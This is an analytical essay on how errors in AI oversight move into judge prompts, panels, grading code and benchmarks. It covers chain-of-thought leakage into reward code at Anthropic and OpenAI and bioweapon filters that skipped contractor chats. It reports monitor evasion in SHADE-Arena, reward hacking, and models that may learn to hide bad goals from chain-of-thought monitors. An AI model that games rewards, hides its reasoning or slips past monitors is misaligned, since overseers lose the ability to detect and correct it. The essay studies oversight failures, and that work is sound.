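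The bottom row is more worrying because, on FORTRESS, the judges gave the right verdict on only half of the answers that a language model had rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. Some of the rewrites may have been faulty, although the researchers looked them over and saw no need for edits.

The harness also alters records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged 81% of 32 records correctly, but they made different errors. Opus missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one of the 16 acceptable records. Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four acceptable records. A company that compared only their accuracy would not see this difference.

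### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, describes this difference with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a judge tells flawed work from sound work. The decision criterion, c, measures how readily it rejects work of either kind. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of flawed work that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate F:

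d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means the judge leans toward rejection.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test how judge models react to a procedural trace, an assistant's account of the steps it claims to have taken. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The judge model receives four candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one. The researchers kept all of this fixed and varied the trace, from none to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement. That claim was false when the recommendation was flawed.

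People who run such systems often worry that a confident trace will make the judge gullible. In 4,551 judgments by five models, the opposite happened. These are the results when the reviews did not name the restaurants they described:

| Trace | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
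| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra verification claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges still caught the flawed recommendations but rejected many more of the sound ones. Half of the recommendations were sound, so accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound recommendations accepted. With the detailed trace, these were 100% and 40%, which gives an accuracy of 70%. To improve, the judges needed to reject fewer sound recommendations. A judge that accepted every sound recommendation but caught only 40% of the flawed ones would also be 70% accurate, but it would need to get better at finding errors.

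The false-alarm figures are more reliable than the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity is measured by d′, which is infinite when a judge catches every error. Researchers therefore apply a standard correction, which makes the result depend partly on how many cases they ran. The errors were also easy to catch, because a review that exposed the problem was always visible. A trace might still hide a subtler error.

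The harm would be greater where most work is sound. Suppose the same rates applied to the health chatbot, with 50 bad answers in every 1,000. Adding a detailed trace would lead the judge to reject about 200 more good answers and prevent less than one miss. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were nearly 300 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues removed part of the effect by labeling each review with the name of its restaurant. Under the most elaborate trace, the labels cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B. In about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, the stated reason was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared once the labels were added. But even with labels, longer traces made three of the models reject more good recommendations. Gemma rejected 5% of them with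 no trace and 30% with the most elaborate one. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

Filtering out uncertain verdicts would not have helped with Qwen. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was nearly 16 points lower when it was wrong.

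### Choosing the judge model

The traces had little effect on the other two models that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Even with the most elaborate trace and no labels, these models rejected 30% and 37% of the good recommendations, while Qwen rejected 96%. A team that had picked Qwen could have improved its results more by changing the model than by adding the labels.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) also suggests that the choice of judge model matters more than the prompt. When the researchers modified the prompt, their judge repeated 92% of its verdicts on 299 conversations. Other judge models agreed with it on only 77% to 90% of verdicts.

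Price is a poor guide to which model to choose. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on two of the three benchmarks in the table and came a close second on the third, at less than a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per point of accuracy. These are small tests of older models, so they are weak evidence about which model to buy now, but they show why a team should test several models on its own material.

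A judge model may also favor models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They then measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of the model it marked. Judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for those models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers.

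### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If judge models made unrelated mistakes, a company could catch one model's errors by adding another. Testing whether their mistakes are unrelated requires correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Two models with unrelated mistakes that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they instead match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance ((0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5). Goel and colleagues' measure works the same way but also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

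Goel and colleagues applied that measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues caution that their results show correlation, not causation.

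Newer models show the same pattern when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in 400 pairs. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but they were wrong on the same pairs 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open models. The stronger judges still made far fewer errors in total, but another strong judge is unlikely to catch the errors that remain.

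The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to use a judge model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies. A judge from another family may still be less biased toward the model it is marking, but a company should not assume it provides an independent check.

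### Panels of judges

Many teams combine several judge models and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on short reasoning questions that 100 people had also answered. Because the models shared so many errors, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. On the main set of questions, the panel was unanimous 319 times and wrong in 9.1% of those cases. If the judges had been independent, the error rate for unanimous verdicts would have been about 0.02%.

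The panel scored 72.0% on the main set, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model on the other two sets. Rewording the prompt did not make the judges more independent, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in models answering legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best one alone.

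Kohli estimated that ten human answers carried as much information as four to six independent ones, which suggests that people share fewer errors than models do. But the comparison favors people because Kohli treated the answer given by most of the 100 people as correct. Any misconception held by that majority would have counted against the models and not against the people.

More independence among judges does not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which roughly doubled the independent information. On general questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A team can find out which arrangement suits its work only by comparing the panel with the panel's best single member on answers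 whose correct verdicts the team already knows.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a result look more certain than it is. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, up to 28% of comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between two sets of responses that disappeared when they counted each question once.

Even a good panel leaves the problem of deciding which of its verdicts to trust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority verdicts were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks, and devised a score for choosing which ones a person should recheck. It combines three warning signs:

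- U, the panel as a whole barely prefers one answer;
- C, individual judges are unsure, or their confidence does not fit what the other judges' responses predict;
- S, the judges' preferences shift when someone swaps the order of the answers or changes the rubric's instructions.

The method converts each sign into a percentile, z, by comparing it with a set of reference cases, and then calculates

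risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

A single extreme sign can therefore raise the score sharply. One unanimous verdict, which was wrong, got a risk score of 0.967 because it was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. When Ba and colleagues kept only the half of the verdicts with the lowest scores, the average error rate fell from 27% to 15%, compared with 17% for the best simpler method they tried. The score can be computed without correct answers, which makes it easy to use, but an error that every judge makes confidently under all conditions will still get a low risk score.

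### Sorting human errors from machine errors

A team makes a displaced human error when it uses a judge prompt without running a test that would have exposed the prompt's flaws, or picks a judge model on price when a small labeled sample would have shown that the model rejects most good work. Treating a panel's unanimous vote as proof, without checking whether its members make the same mistakes, is another displaced human error.

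Gemma's remaining false alarms are better described as machine error. It had clear instructions and labeled reviews, but it still rejected more good recommendations when the assistant gave a longer account of its work. Somebody chose to include the trace, but before Chen and colleagues' experiment, a careful engineer could reasonably have expected it to help. An engineer who knows the result and includes the trace without testing it has less excuse.

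Verdicts that change with the wording are harder to classify. If the prompt is ambiguous, the person who wrote it may be at fault, and careful people given both versions would probably disagree too. If people judge both versions the same way and the model does not, the error is mostly the model's. Subasic and colleagues' annotators were more consistent than the models, which suggests machine error in many of their cases. But a team also makes a mistake if it learns that its verdicts depend on the phrasing and keeps using a single prompt to block answers.

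The unlabeled restaurant reviews are another unclear case. If a program dropped the names before the reviews reached the judge model, that was a tooling error. The model's refusal to approve a recommendation it could not verify might then be sensible, and a careful person might have refused too. Chen and colleagues did not give the tasks to human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of those rejections people would also have made.

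## Errors in grading code and training pipelines

Every AI overseer depends on code that selects the text the judge model receives, runs any tests, turns the result into a number and determines which cases get a score. If that code drops the restaurant names from customer reviews, a clearer rubric or a better judge model won't restore them. A training pipeline is the chain of programs that collects a model's practice answers, scores them and updates the model, so a tooling error there can also change the model itself.

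### From an intention to a score

Suppose the health chatbot's developer wants to reward only the answer that the user sees. Each attempt at the ibuprofen question, called an episode, leaves a record of the question, the leaflet, the final answer and the chain of thought, which is the text the chatbot writes while working toward an answer. The code should give the judge model everything except the chain of thought. If a programmer passes along the whole record by mistake, no error message will appear and the scores will look normal.

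A field can also mislead a grader when it is there for a good reason. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the automated monitor that looks for reward hacking in the company's training runs. The monitor detected about 90% of a varied set of reward hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue. It missed one because the model's instructions permitted the behavior. Anthropic puts such permissions into some training prompts so that a model that learns a shortcut is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. A monitor that takes the permission at face value will overlook the shortcut.

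For programming tasks, the score often comes from tests instead of a judge model. The grading code sets up a fresh computer environment, adds the model's program, runs the tests and records which ones pass. A correct program can fail because the environment is missing a software package, and a broken one can pass because a test checks too little.

Somebody also has to decide what the code does when no result comes back. Suppose the judge model would pass 80% of the chatbot's answers, but 4% of the requests to it time out, equally often for good and bad answers. The pass rate is 76.8% if the code records timeouts as fails, 80.8% if it records them as passes, and the correct 80% if it leaves them out. But if long answers time out most often and are also the worst, leaving timeouts out will make the published rate too high.

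Tooling errors are easier to agree on than rubric errors once someone has found them. Doctors may argue about how much weight a list of symptoms deserves, but nobody at a company that has decided to keep the chain of thought away from its graders will argue that it should have got through. Finding these errors is the difficulty, because someone has to look at what the code actually did.

### Anthropic's reward code and the chain of thought

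Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. If the reward also depends on that text, training can remove the signs without changing the behavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* says the chain of thought is informative partly because, like a person's private thoughts, it is not punished.

The intended reward is a function of the question and the answer, R(q, a). If the code also passes the chain of thought, c, to the grader, the reward becomes R(q, c, a). This does direct harm only if changing c would change the reward when q and a stay the same. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will return the same result with or without the chain of thought, but a language model that reads the whole record may score the same answer differently.

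In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its account of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought. The system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reported an exception, in which a technical error by Anthropic let the chain of thought affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These fell disproportionately in the later parts of training, and in all of them a simulated user was asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

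On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its reward code had been able to read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. This second error had already affected Opus 4.6 when Anthropic published its reassuring figure of 0.01% for that model.

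Anthropic names the models that the larger error affected but doesn't give dates. The error must have begun before February 11, 2026, because an Anthropic risk report from that date covers the finished Opus 4.6, so nearly eight weeks or more passed between the first affected training run and the disclosure. Anthropic doesn't explain in its passage on the error how staff found it, and the company redacted some of the surrounding text to protect intellectual property.

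According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates that chains of thought also leaked into reward calculations for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in at least 2.7% of episodes. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. These figures don't show whether the later leak came from the same mistake or a new one.

Anthropic does not know how much the April error changed its models. In some cases, the reward code that could read the chain of thought included preference models, which score responses by what people are likely to prefer. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an episode in which the model being trained had written about cutting corners. The error may have had no effect where the reward code only checked whether the model finished an office task, since that check doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

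SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task along with its main one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its chain of thought 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the rate of undetected success in cases with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to 3.8%. These differences at first seem to implicate training that penalized revealing thoughts, since such training would produce a change in this direction.

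Several other things could also have caused it. The models became more capable, and Opus 4.6 was first trained on chains of thought from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic considers a possible cause. The test itself may also be unreliable. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, writes in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had privately told it of methodological problems in the SHADE-Arena experiments, and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. METR took this as a small reason to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Investigators measuring the damage from one tooling error may therefore have to rely on a test that has errors of its own.

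In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), the AI safety organization Redwood Research points out that Anthropic relies little on the chain of thought in its case that its models are safe. Redwood also does not consider these incidents typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic judges itself more harshly in one respect, saying that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

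This mistake could also have happened with human judges, because somebody has to program what their screens show. But a person who knew the policy and saw the chatbot's private reasoning would probably have asked about it on the first day, whereas a judge model just scores the text it receives.

Anthropic did review its training episodes, but to look for strange behavior by the model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, with researchers reading many of the summaries. A transcript contains the same chain of thought whether or not the reward code has read it, so this review could have continued indefinitely without exposing the error. Finding it required inspecting the input to the reward code. A modest random sample of that input would probably have caught the 8% error and missed the one below 0.01%.

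Passing the wrong field to a function is an ordinary software error. It still counts as error displacement, because automated grading created the task of choosing the grader's input in code and removed the person who might have noticed the mistake. The displacement is only partial, though. No human team ever graded reinforcement learning on this scale, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with the new one.

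### The same mistake at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought automatically and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI found that graders, which were language models whose scores helped set the reward, had been able to read the chain of thought in some of the training of several GPT-5-series models. Redwood's review of the Anthropic incident had earlier congratulated OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training away from the chain of thought.

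OpenAI published an investigation into its accidental grading of chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), and gave Redwood Research an early draft. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the error is unlikely to have done serious damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI discovered the error in retrospect, after it had lasted through the training and release of more than one model.

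OpenAI gives three pieces of evidence that the error did no clear harm. First, a grader that could read the chain of thought agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders that could not read it but had slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Second, OpenAI tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Third, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, though it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

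The remaining evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI deliberately let graders score chains of thought and checked whether the chains of thought changed. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model. The properties OpenAI measured did not change with the amounts of training it tried.

News of the error raised concern about deploying the models, and Redwood's reviewer estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the increase. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model's chain of thought mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the score in only those episodes. That would be 15 episodes in every million (0.1% of 1.5%; the review misplaces a decimal point and prints ten times that share). The model might learn to leave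 out such remarks while the rest of its chain of thought stayed the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could not exclude this. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of episodes anyway, and an extra 1% of disagreement due to the chain of thought would be hard to see against that background. One percent can still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. On that assumption, the number of tokens in episodes where the chain of thought changed the score could be as high as

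1% × 1.5% × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion.

A better measure would compare the size of the effect with the ordinary variation in rewards. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the part of the reward that is due to the chain of thought, and σ_R the standard deviation of the whole reward. Redwood estimates that training on N episodes then changes the chain of thought about as much as training on

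N × σ_c / σ_R

episodes in which the reward depended on nothing else. If the ratio were one in 10,000, a million episodes would have the effect of 100. The formula holds for a simple form of reinforcement learning with small updates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it for larger systems. It says that a figure of this kind from OpenAI would have been helpful.

OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly fill the gap. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they tested, such as how confident the chain of thought sounds. But training may change different properties at different speeds, and OpenAI did not test whether a model stops making rare remarks about bad goals. Redwood estimates a chance of around 3% that the error suppressed such remarks. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the 15-in-a-million scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

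How convincing this evidence is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company added information to its post that answered Redwood's most important questions, but it withheld the amount of reinforcement learning involved, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers the post very reasonable if the missing facts are favorable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade. Outsiders who want to judge the harm from a tooling error will usually have to rely on the company's account in this way, because the organization that made the error holds the relevant logs.

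Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal whether a model was taking damaging actions, but it would no longer provide earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. This loss also matters for later models, because OpenAI trains some of them partly on the outputs of previous ones.

Correcting the reward code and rescoring stored answers does not change a model that has already learned from the wrong rewards. The company has to train the model again, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant, or try to show that the damage is small. Redwood warns against treating the corrected code as proof that the chain of thought is reliable. Rewarding a model's answers can also change its chain of thought, and Redwood thinks this effect or inheritance from earlier models may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

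Human graders might have made the exposure obvious, as at Anthropic, but it could still have affected their grades. A person who has just read a careful-looking chain of thought may judge the answer more favorably without realizing why. Automation helped create OpenAI's error, but it also helped find it, through an automated scan that could search old training runs far more thoroughly than people could.

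Two companies with the same policy made the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic made it more than once. This fits Reason's point that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, and it suggests that the task itself, rather than individual carelessness, leads to mistakes. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of AI development to AI systems. If an AI system writes the faulty code, the coding error is the machine's, and any human error lies in accepting the code without an adequate check.

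### Automated tests that misjudge the work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which for programming and office tasks is usually a program. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They found scoring flaws that led to overestimates of agents' performance by 38% and 40%, because agents received credit for work they had not done. They also found that performance was underestimated by 28% on a set of web-browsing tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. Some of the websites had changed since the benchmark's developers wrote the checks, so agents could do a task correctly and still fail.

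Errors in both directions are harder to allow for than a consistent bias. If every test were too generous, a company could treat its scores as upper limits and might still rank its models correctly. When some tests are too generous and others too strict, the ranking can depend on which tasks each model is good at.

Human reviewers could have avoided much of this. A person who watched the agent would usually notice that it had done nothing useful, or that a website's new layout had broken the check. The overestimates are good examples of displaced error, because the benchmark's developers left out of the program something that a human judge would have known. The OSWorld error is closer to an ordinary maintenance problem. The checks were presumably right when their developers wrote them, and any program that depends on other people's websites will eventually need repair. But a human judge would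 have adjusted to the new layout, so the wrong verdicts were still partly a result of automation.

SWE-bench Verified is a more troubling case, because people had already checked it. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model edits a project's code and is graded on whether the edit passes tests written by the project's developers. In 2024 OpenAI had professional software developers screen the problems and remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

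In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required one particular implementation, and others checked for features the problem description had not mentioned. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped using the benchmark to measure progress.

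OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not estimate how often such tests are wrong in general. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still a serious error rate for comparing the best models, which may differ by only a few points.

The developers' tests may have been fine when they wrote them. A developer who has just fixed a bug needs a test that will fail if the bug comes back, and that test can safely refer to details of the developer's own solution. But the benchmark used such tests to judge every possible solution, including good ones that work differently. A maintainer who read one of these good solutions would probably accept it. The faulty tests are therefore a clear case of displacement, in which a specification that was adequate for one purpose replaced a person who could have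 recognized an unexpected but correct answer.

Having people review each solution would probably have prevented this fault, but it would have taken a lot more work. Professionals reviewed the tests in advance with exactly this fault in mind, and that did not prevent it. They had to imagine all the correct solutions that a test might reject, whereas the later auditors could look at solutions that models had written. A company that replaces reviewers of outputs with reviewers of tests should not assume that the new reviewers will catch the same errors.

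How far a scoring error spreads depends on where it is. An audit with BenchJack, an AI system that searches benchmarks for flaws, found that most flaws affected either one task or all of them. This is to be expected, because a mistake in the test for one problem affects only that problem, while a mistake in the shared code that runs the tests or reads their results can affect every score. The middle form of the displacement claim, that moved errors affect more cases, is therefore right about shared code but often wrong about individual tests.

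Some errors in published scores do not come from moving human error into specifications or tools. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company published incorrect results for a test involving impossible programming tasks. It printed the correct numbers in another document on August 5, 2025, and corrected the original on September 2. People could just as easily have miscopied scores produced by human reviewers, so a mistake like this does not count against automating oversight.

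### Checks that did not run

Oversight can also fail when a case never reaches the overseer. Missed cases produce no verdicts, so they don't change the measured error rate, however many there are.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 describes a minor example. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Staff knew about the failure and did a basic human check, which found no sign that the unscanned tasks were more worrying than the rest. METR wrote that this substantially reduced its uncertainty. It was an ordinary software failure, and it did little harm because someone had counted the missed tasks and had people look at them.

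A much longer gap affected Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. According to Webull's account of the same risk report, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

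The filters themselves had done well in testing. When Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts on Opus 4 with the new safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response. That result was evidence about the conversations that passed through the filters, and it gave no information about conversations that went around them. A company can estimate a filter's miss rate accurately and still have no idea how much harmful material gets through overall. If a filter misses a fraction m of harmful answers and covers a fraction k of them, the share that gets through is

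1 − k(1 − m).

If a filter checks only 90% of harmful answers and catches 99% of those it checks, about 11% get through. Catching every harmful answer it checks would reduce that to 10%, while checking every conversation would reduce it to 1%.

METR also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which OpenAI has since addressed. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, and points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI systems had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. The monitoring may work well for the behavior it was built to find, but the incident is good evidence that a mistake in setting up an evaluation can recur many times before anyone notices it.

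The contractors' 133 million conversations over about eleven months came to roughly 400,000 a day, too many for people to review them all. Human review would have had coverage gaps too, probably much larger ones, because a manager has to choose a small sample and may leave out contractors altogether on the assumption that they are trustworthy. If Anthropic's staff made a similar assumption when they set up the filters, automation failed to remove an error that also occurs in human review. If they intended to cover contractors but a programmer didn't connect those conversations to the filters, it was a tooling error in a task that the filters created.

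Either way, human reviewers assigned to the contractors' conversations might have noticed the gap, because people with an empty queue tend to ask why. A filter that receives no conversations raises no alarms, and its log looks much like that of a filter that has found nothing wrong. On any day of those eleven months, someone could have found the gap by comparing the number of conversations the filters had examined with the number the contractors had held.

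## Estimating total error with human reliability analysis

A company may know many ways its rubric, judge prompt or code could be wrong without knowing whether its AI overseer will make more errors than the reviewers it replaces. Having both judge the same answers helps, but the test may leave out the same cases that the rubric's author forgot. Human reliability analysis (HRA) can supplement the test with an estimate of total error.

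### From a list of mistakes to a probability

Kelly and Boring divide HRA into three steps. The analyst identifies the errors people might make, models how those errors could combine to cause a failure, and quantifies how likely each error is. In a power plant, the analyst identifies errors by reading the procedures and walking through the job with the people who do it. For a rubric, the analyst would ask the author where each criterion came from, who checked it, and which kinds of bad answer it is meant to catch.

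THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, covers all three steps. As HSE describes it, the analyst breaks a job into small tasks, looks up a basic error probability for each in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions, such as stress or equipment design, that make errors more or less likely.

These adjustments can matter more than the basic figure. HSE gives an example from a quicker method called HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. The analyst starts with a 0.003 probability of error in restoring a system to its proper state by following a procedure. The operator is inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to a familiar one, and misjudges the risk, so the analyst multiplies by 1.8, 6 and 3.4. The result is 0.11, about 37 times the starting figure. Each multiplier depends partly on the analyst's opinion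 of how strongly the condition applies, and HSE warns that two analysts can get very different answers for the same task.

THERP then arranges the tasks in an event tree. Each task splits into a success branch and a failure branch, and the next task splits again. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in failure. Suppose a rubric's author has a 0.3 chance of leaving out an important class of faults, and a colleague who checks the rubric has a 0.2 chance of not noticing. The tree has three paths:

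| Author | Checker | Probability of the path | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Includes the class (0.7) | Nothing to find | 0.70 | Sound rubric |
| Omits it (0.3) | Notices (0.8) | 0.24 | Author repairs the rubric |
| Omits it (0.3) | Does not notice (0.2) | 0.06 | Omission survives |

A real rubric could have several such gaps, each a path to failure. According to HSE, analysts can add the main failure probabilities together if all of them are 0.01 or smaller. For two independent errors with probabilities of 0.01, the sum is 0.02, and the exact chance of at least one error is 0.0199. With probabilities of 0.3, the sum is 0.6 but the exact chance is 0.51, so an analyst who expects rubric authors to make mistakes often should work through the whole tree.

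### Dependence between the author and the checker

The tree above treats the checker's failure as independent of the author's, which is often doubtful. THERP lets the analyst choose one of five levels of dependence, according to how closely the tasks are related in purpose, place and time. If k is the probability that the checker would fail independently, the probability of failing after the author has failed is:

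| Dependence | Equation | If k = 0.2 | If k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | k | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula. If d is the degree of dependence, the checker's probability of failure is

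d + (1 − d)k,

where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the checker automatically repeats the author's failure in a fraction d of cases and checks properly in the rest. Under high dependence, a company that finds a checker ten times as careful lowers the chance of failure only from 0.60 to 0.51. If it keeps the original checker and makes the check independent, the chance falls to 0.20.

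### An example with assumed numbers

The inputs below are assumptions picked for easy arithmetic, and none is a measurement of a real overseer.

- The health chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and 10,000 of them are bad.
- Human reviewers miss 20% of the bad answers, independently and whatever the fault.
- With a sound rubric, the AI overseer misses 3% of the bad answers at random.
- The rubric's author has a 0.3 chance of omitting a class of faults, such as dangerous drug combinations, that accounts for 2,000 of the bad answers.
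- The checker fails to notice the omission with probability 0.2, or 0.6 under high dependence.
- If the omission survives, the overseer passes every bad answer in that class.

Human reviewers would miss 2,000 bad answers, and the overseer with a sound rubric would miss 300. If the omission stays in the rubric, the overseer passes all 2,000 bad answers in the affected class and 3% of the other 8,000, for a total of 2,240. Human reviewers would have missed only 400 of the bad answers in that class.

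The omission survives with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if the checker is independent, and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 under high dependence. The expected numbers of misses are therefore

0.94 × 300 + 0.06 × 2,240 ≈ 416

and

0.82 × 300 + 0.18 × 2,240 ≈ 649.

On these assumptions, some human error has moved into the rubric, but the total has still fallen by about two-thirds or more. With no useful check, the expected number of misses would be 882. The overseer would do worse than the reviewers on average only if the omission had more than an 88% chance of surviving. The strong displacement claim, that automation does not reduce total error, is therefore false by a wide margin in this example, at least for misses. A full comparison would also count the good answers that each side rejects.

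The average of 649 missed answers combines two outcomes. An overseer of this kind misses about 300 answers if the rubric lacks the gap and about 2,240 if the rubric has it. More batches would not even out this difference, because the total over ten batches of the same size would be about 3,000 or about 22,400 unless somebody corrected the rubric. If the reviewers' misses really were independent, their total would stay close to 2,000 in each batch, usually between about 1,920 and 2,080.

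The other is that the improvement occurs entirely outside the class. Under high dependence, the expected number of misses outside the class falls from 1,600 to 240. Within the class it rises from 400 to 409, because a small chance of missing everything offsets a large chance of missing very little. If the company bought the overseer mainly to catch dangerous drug combinations, it would, on average, have gained nothing for that purpose.

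### Why more verdicts do not help with an omission

Companies often try to reduce errors by asking for several verdicts and taking the majority. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad answers independently, the majority misses an answer when two or all three of them do:

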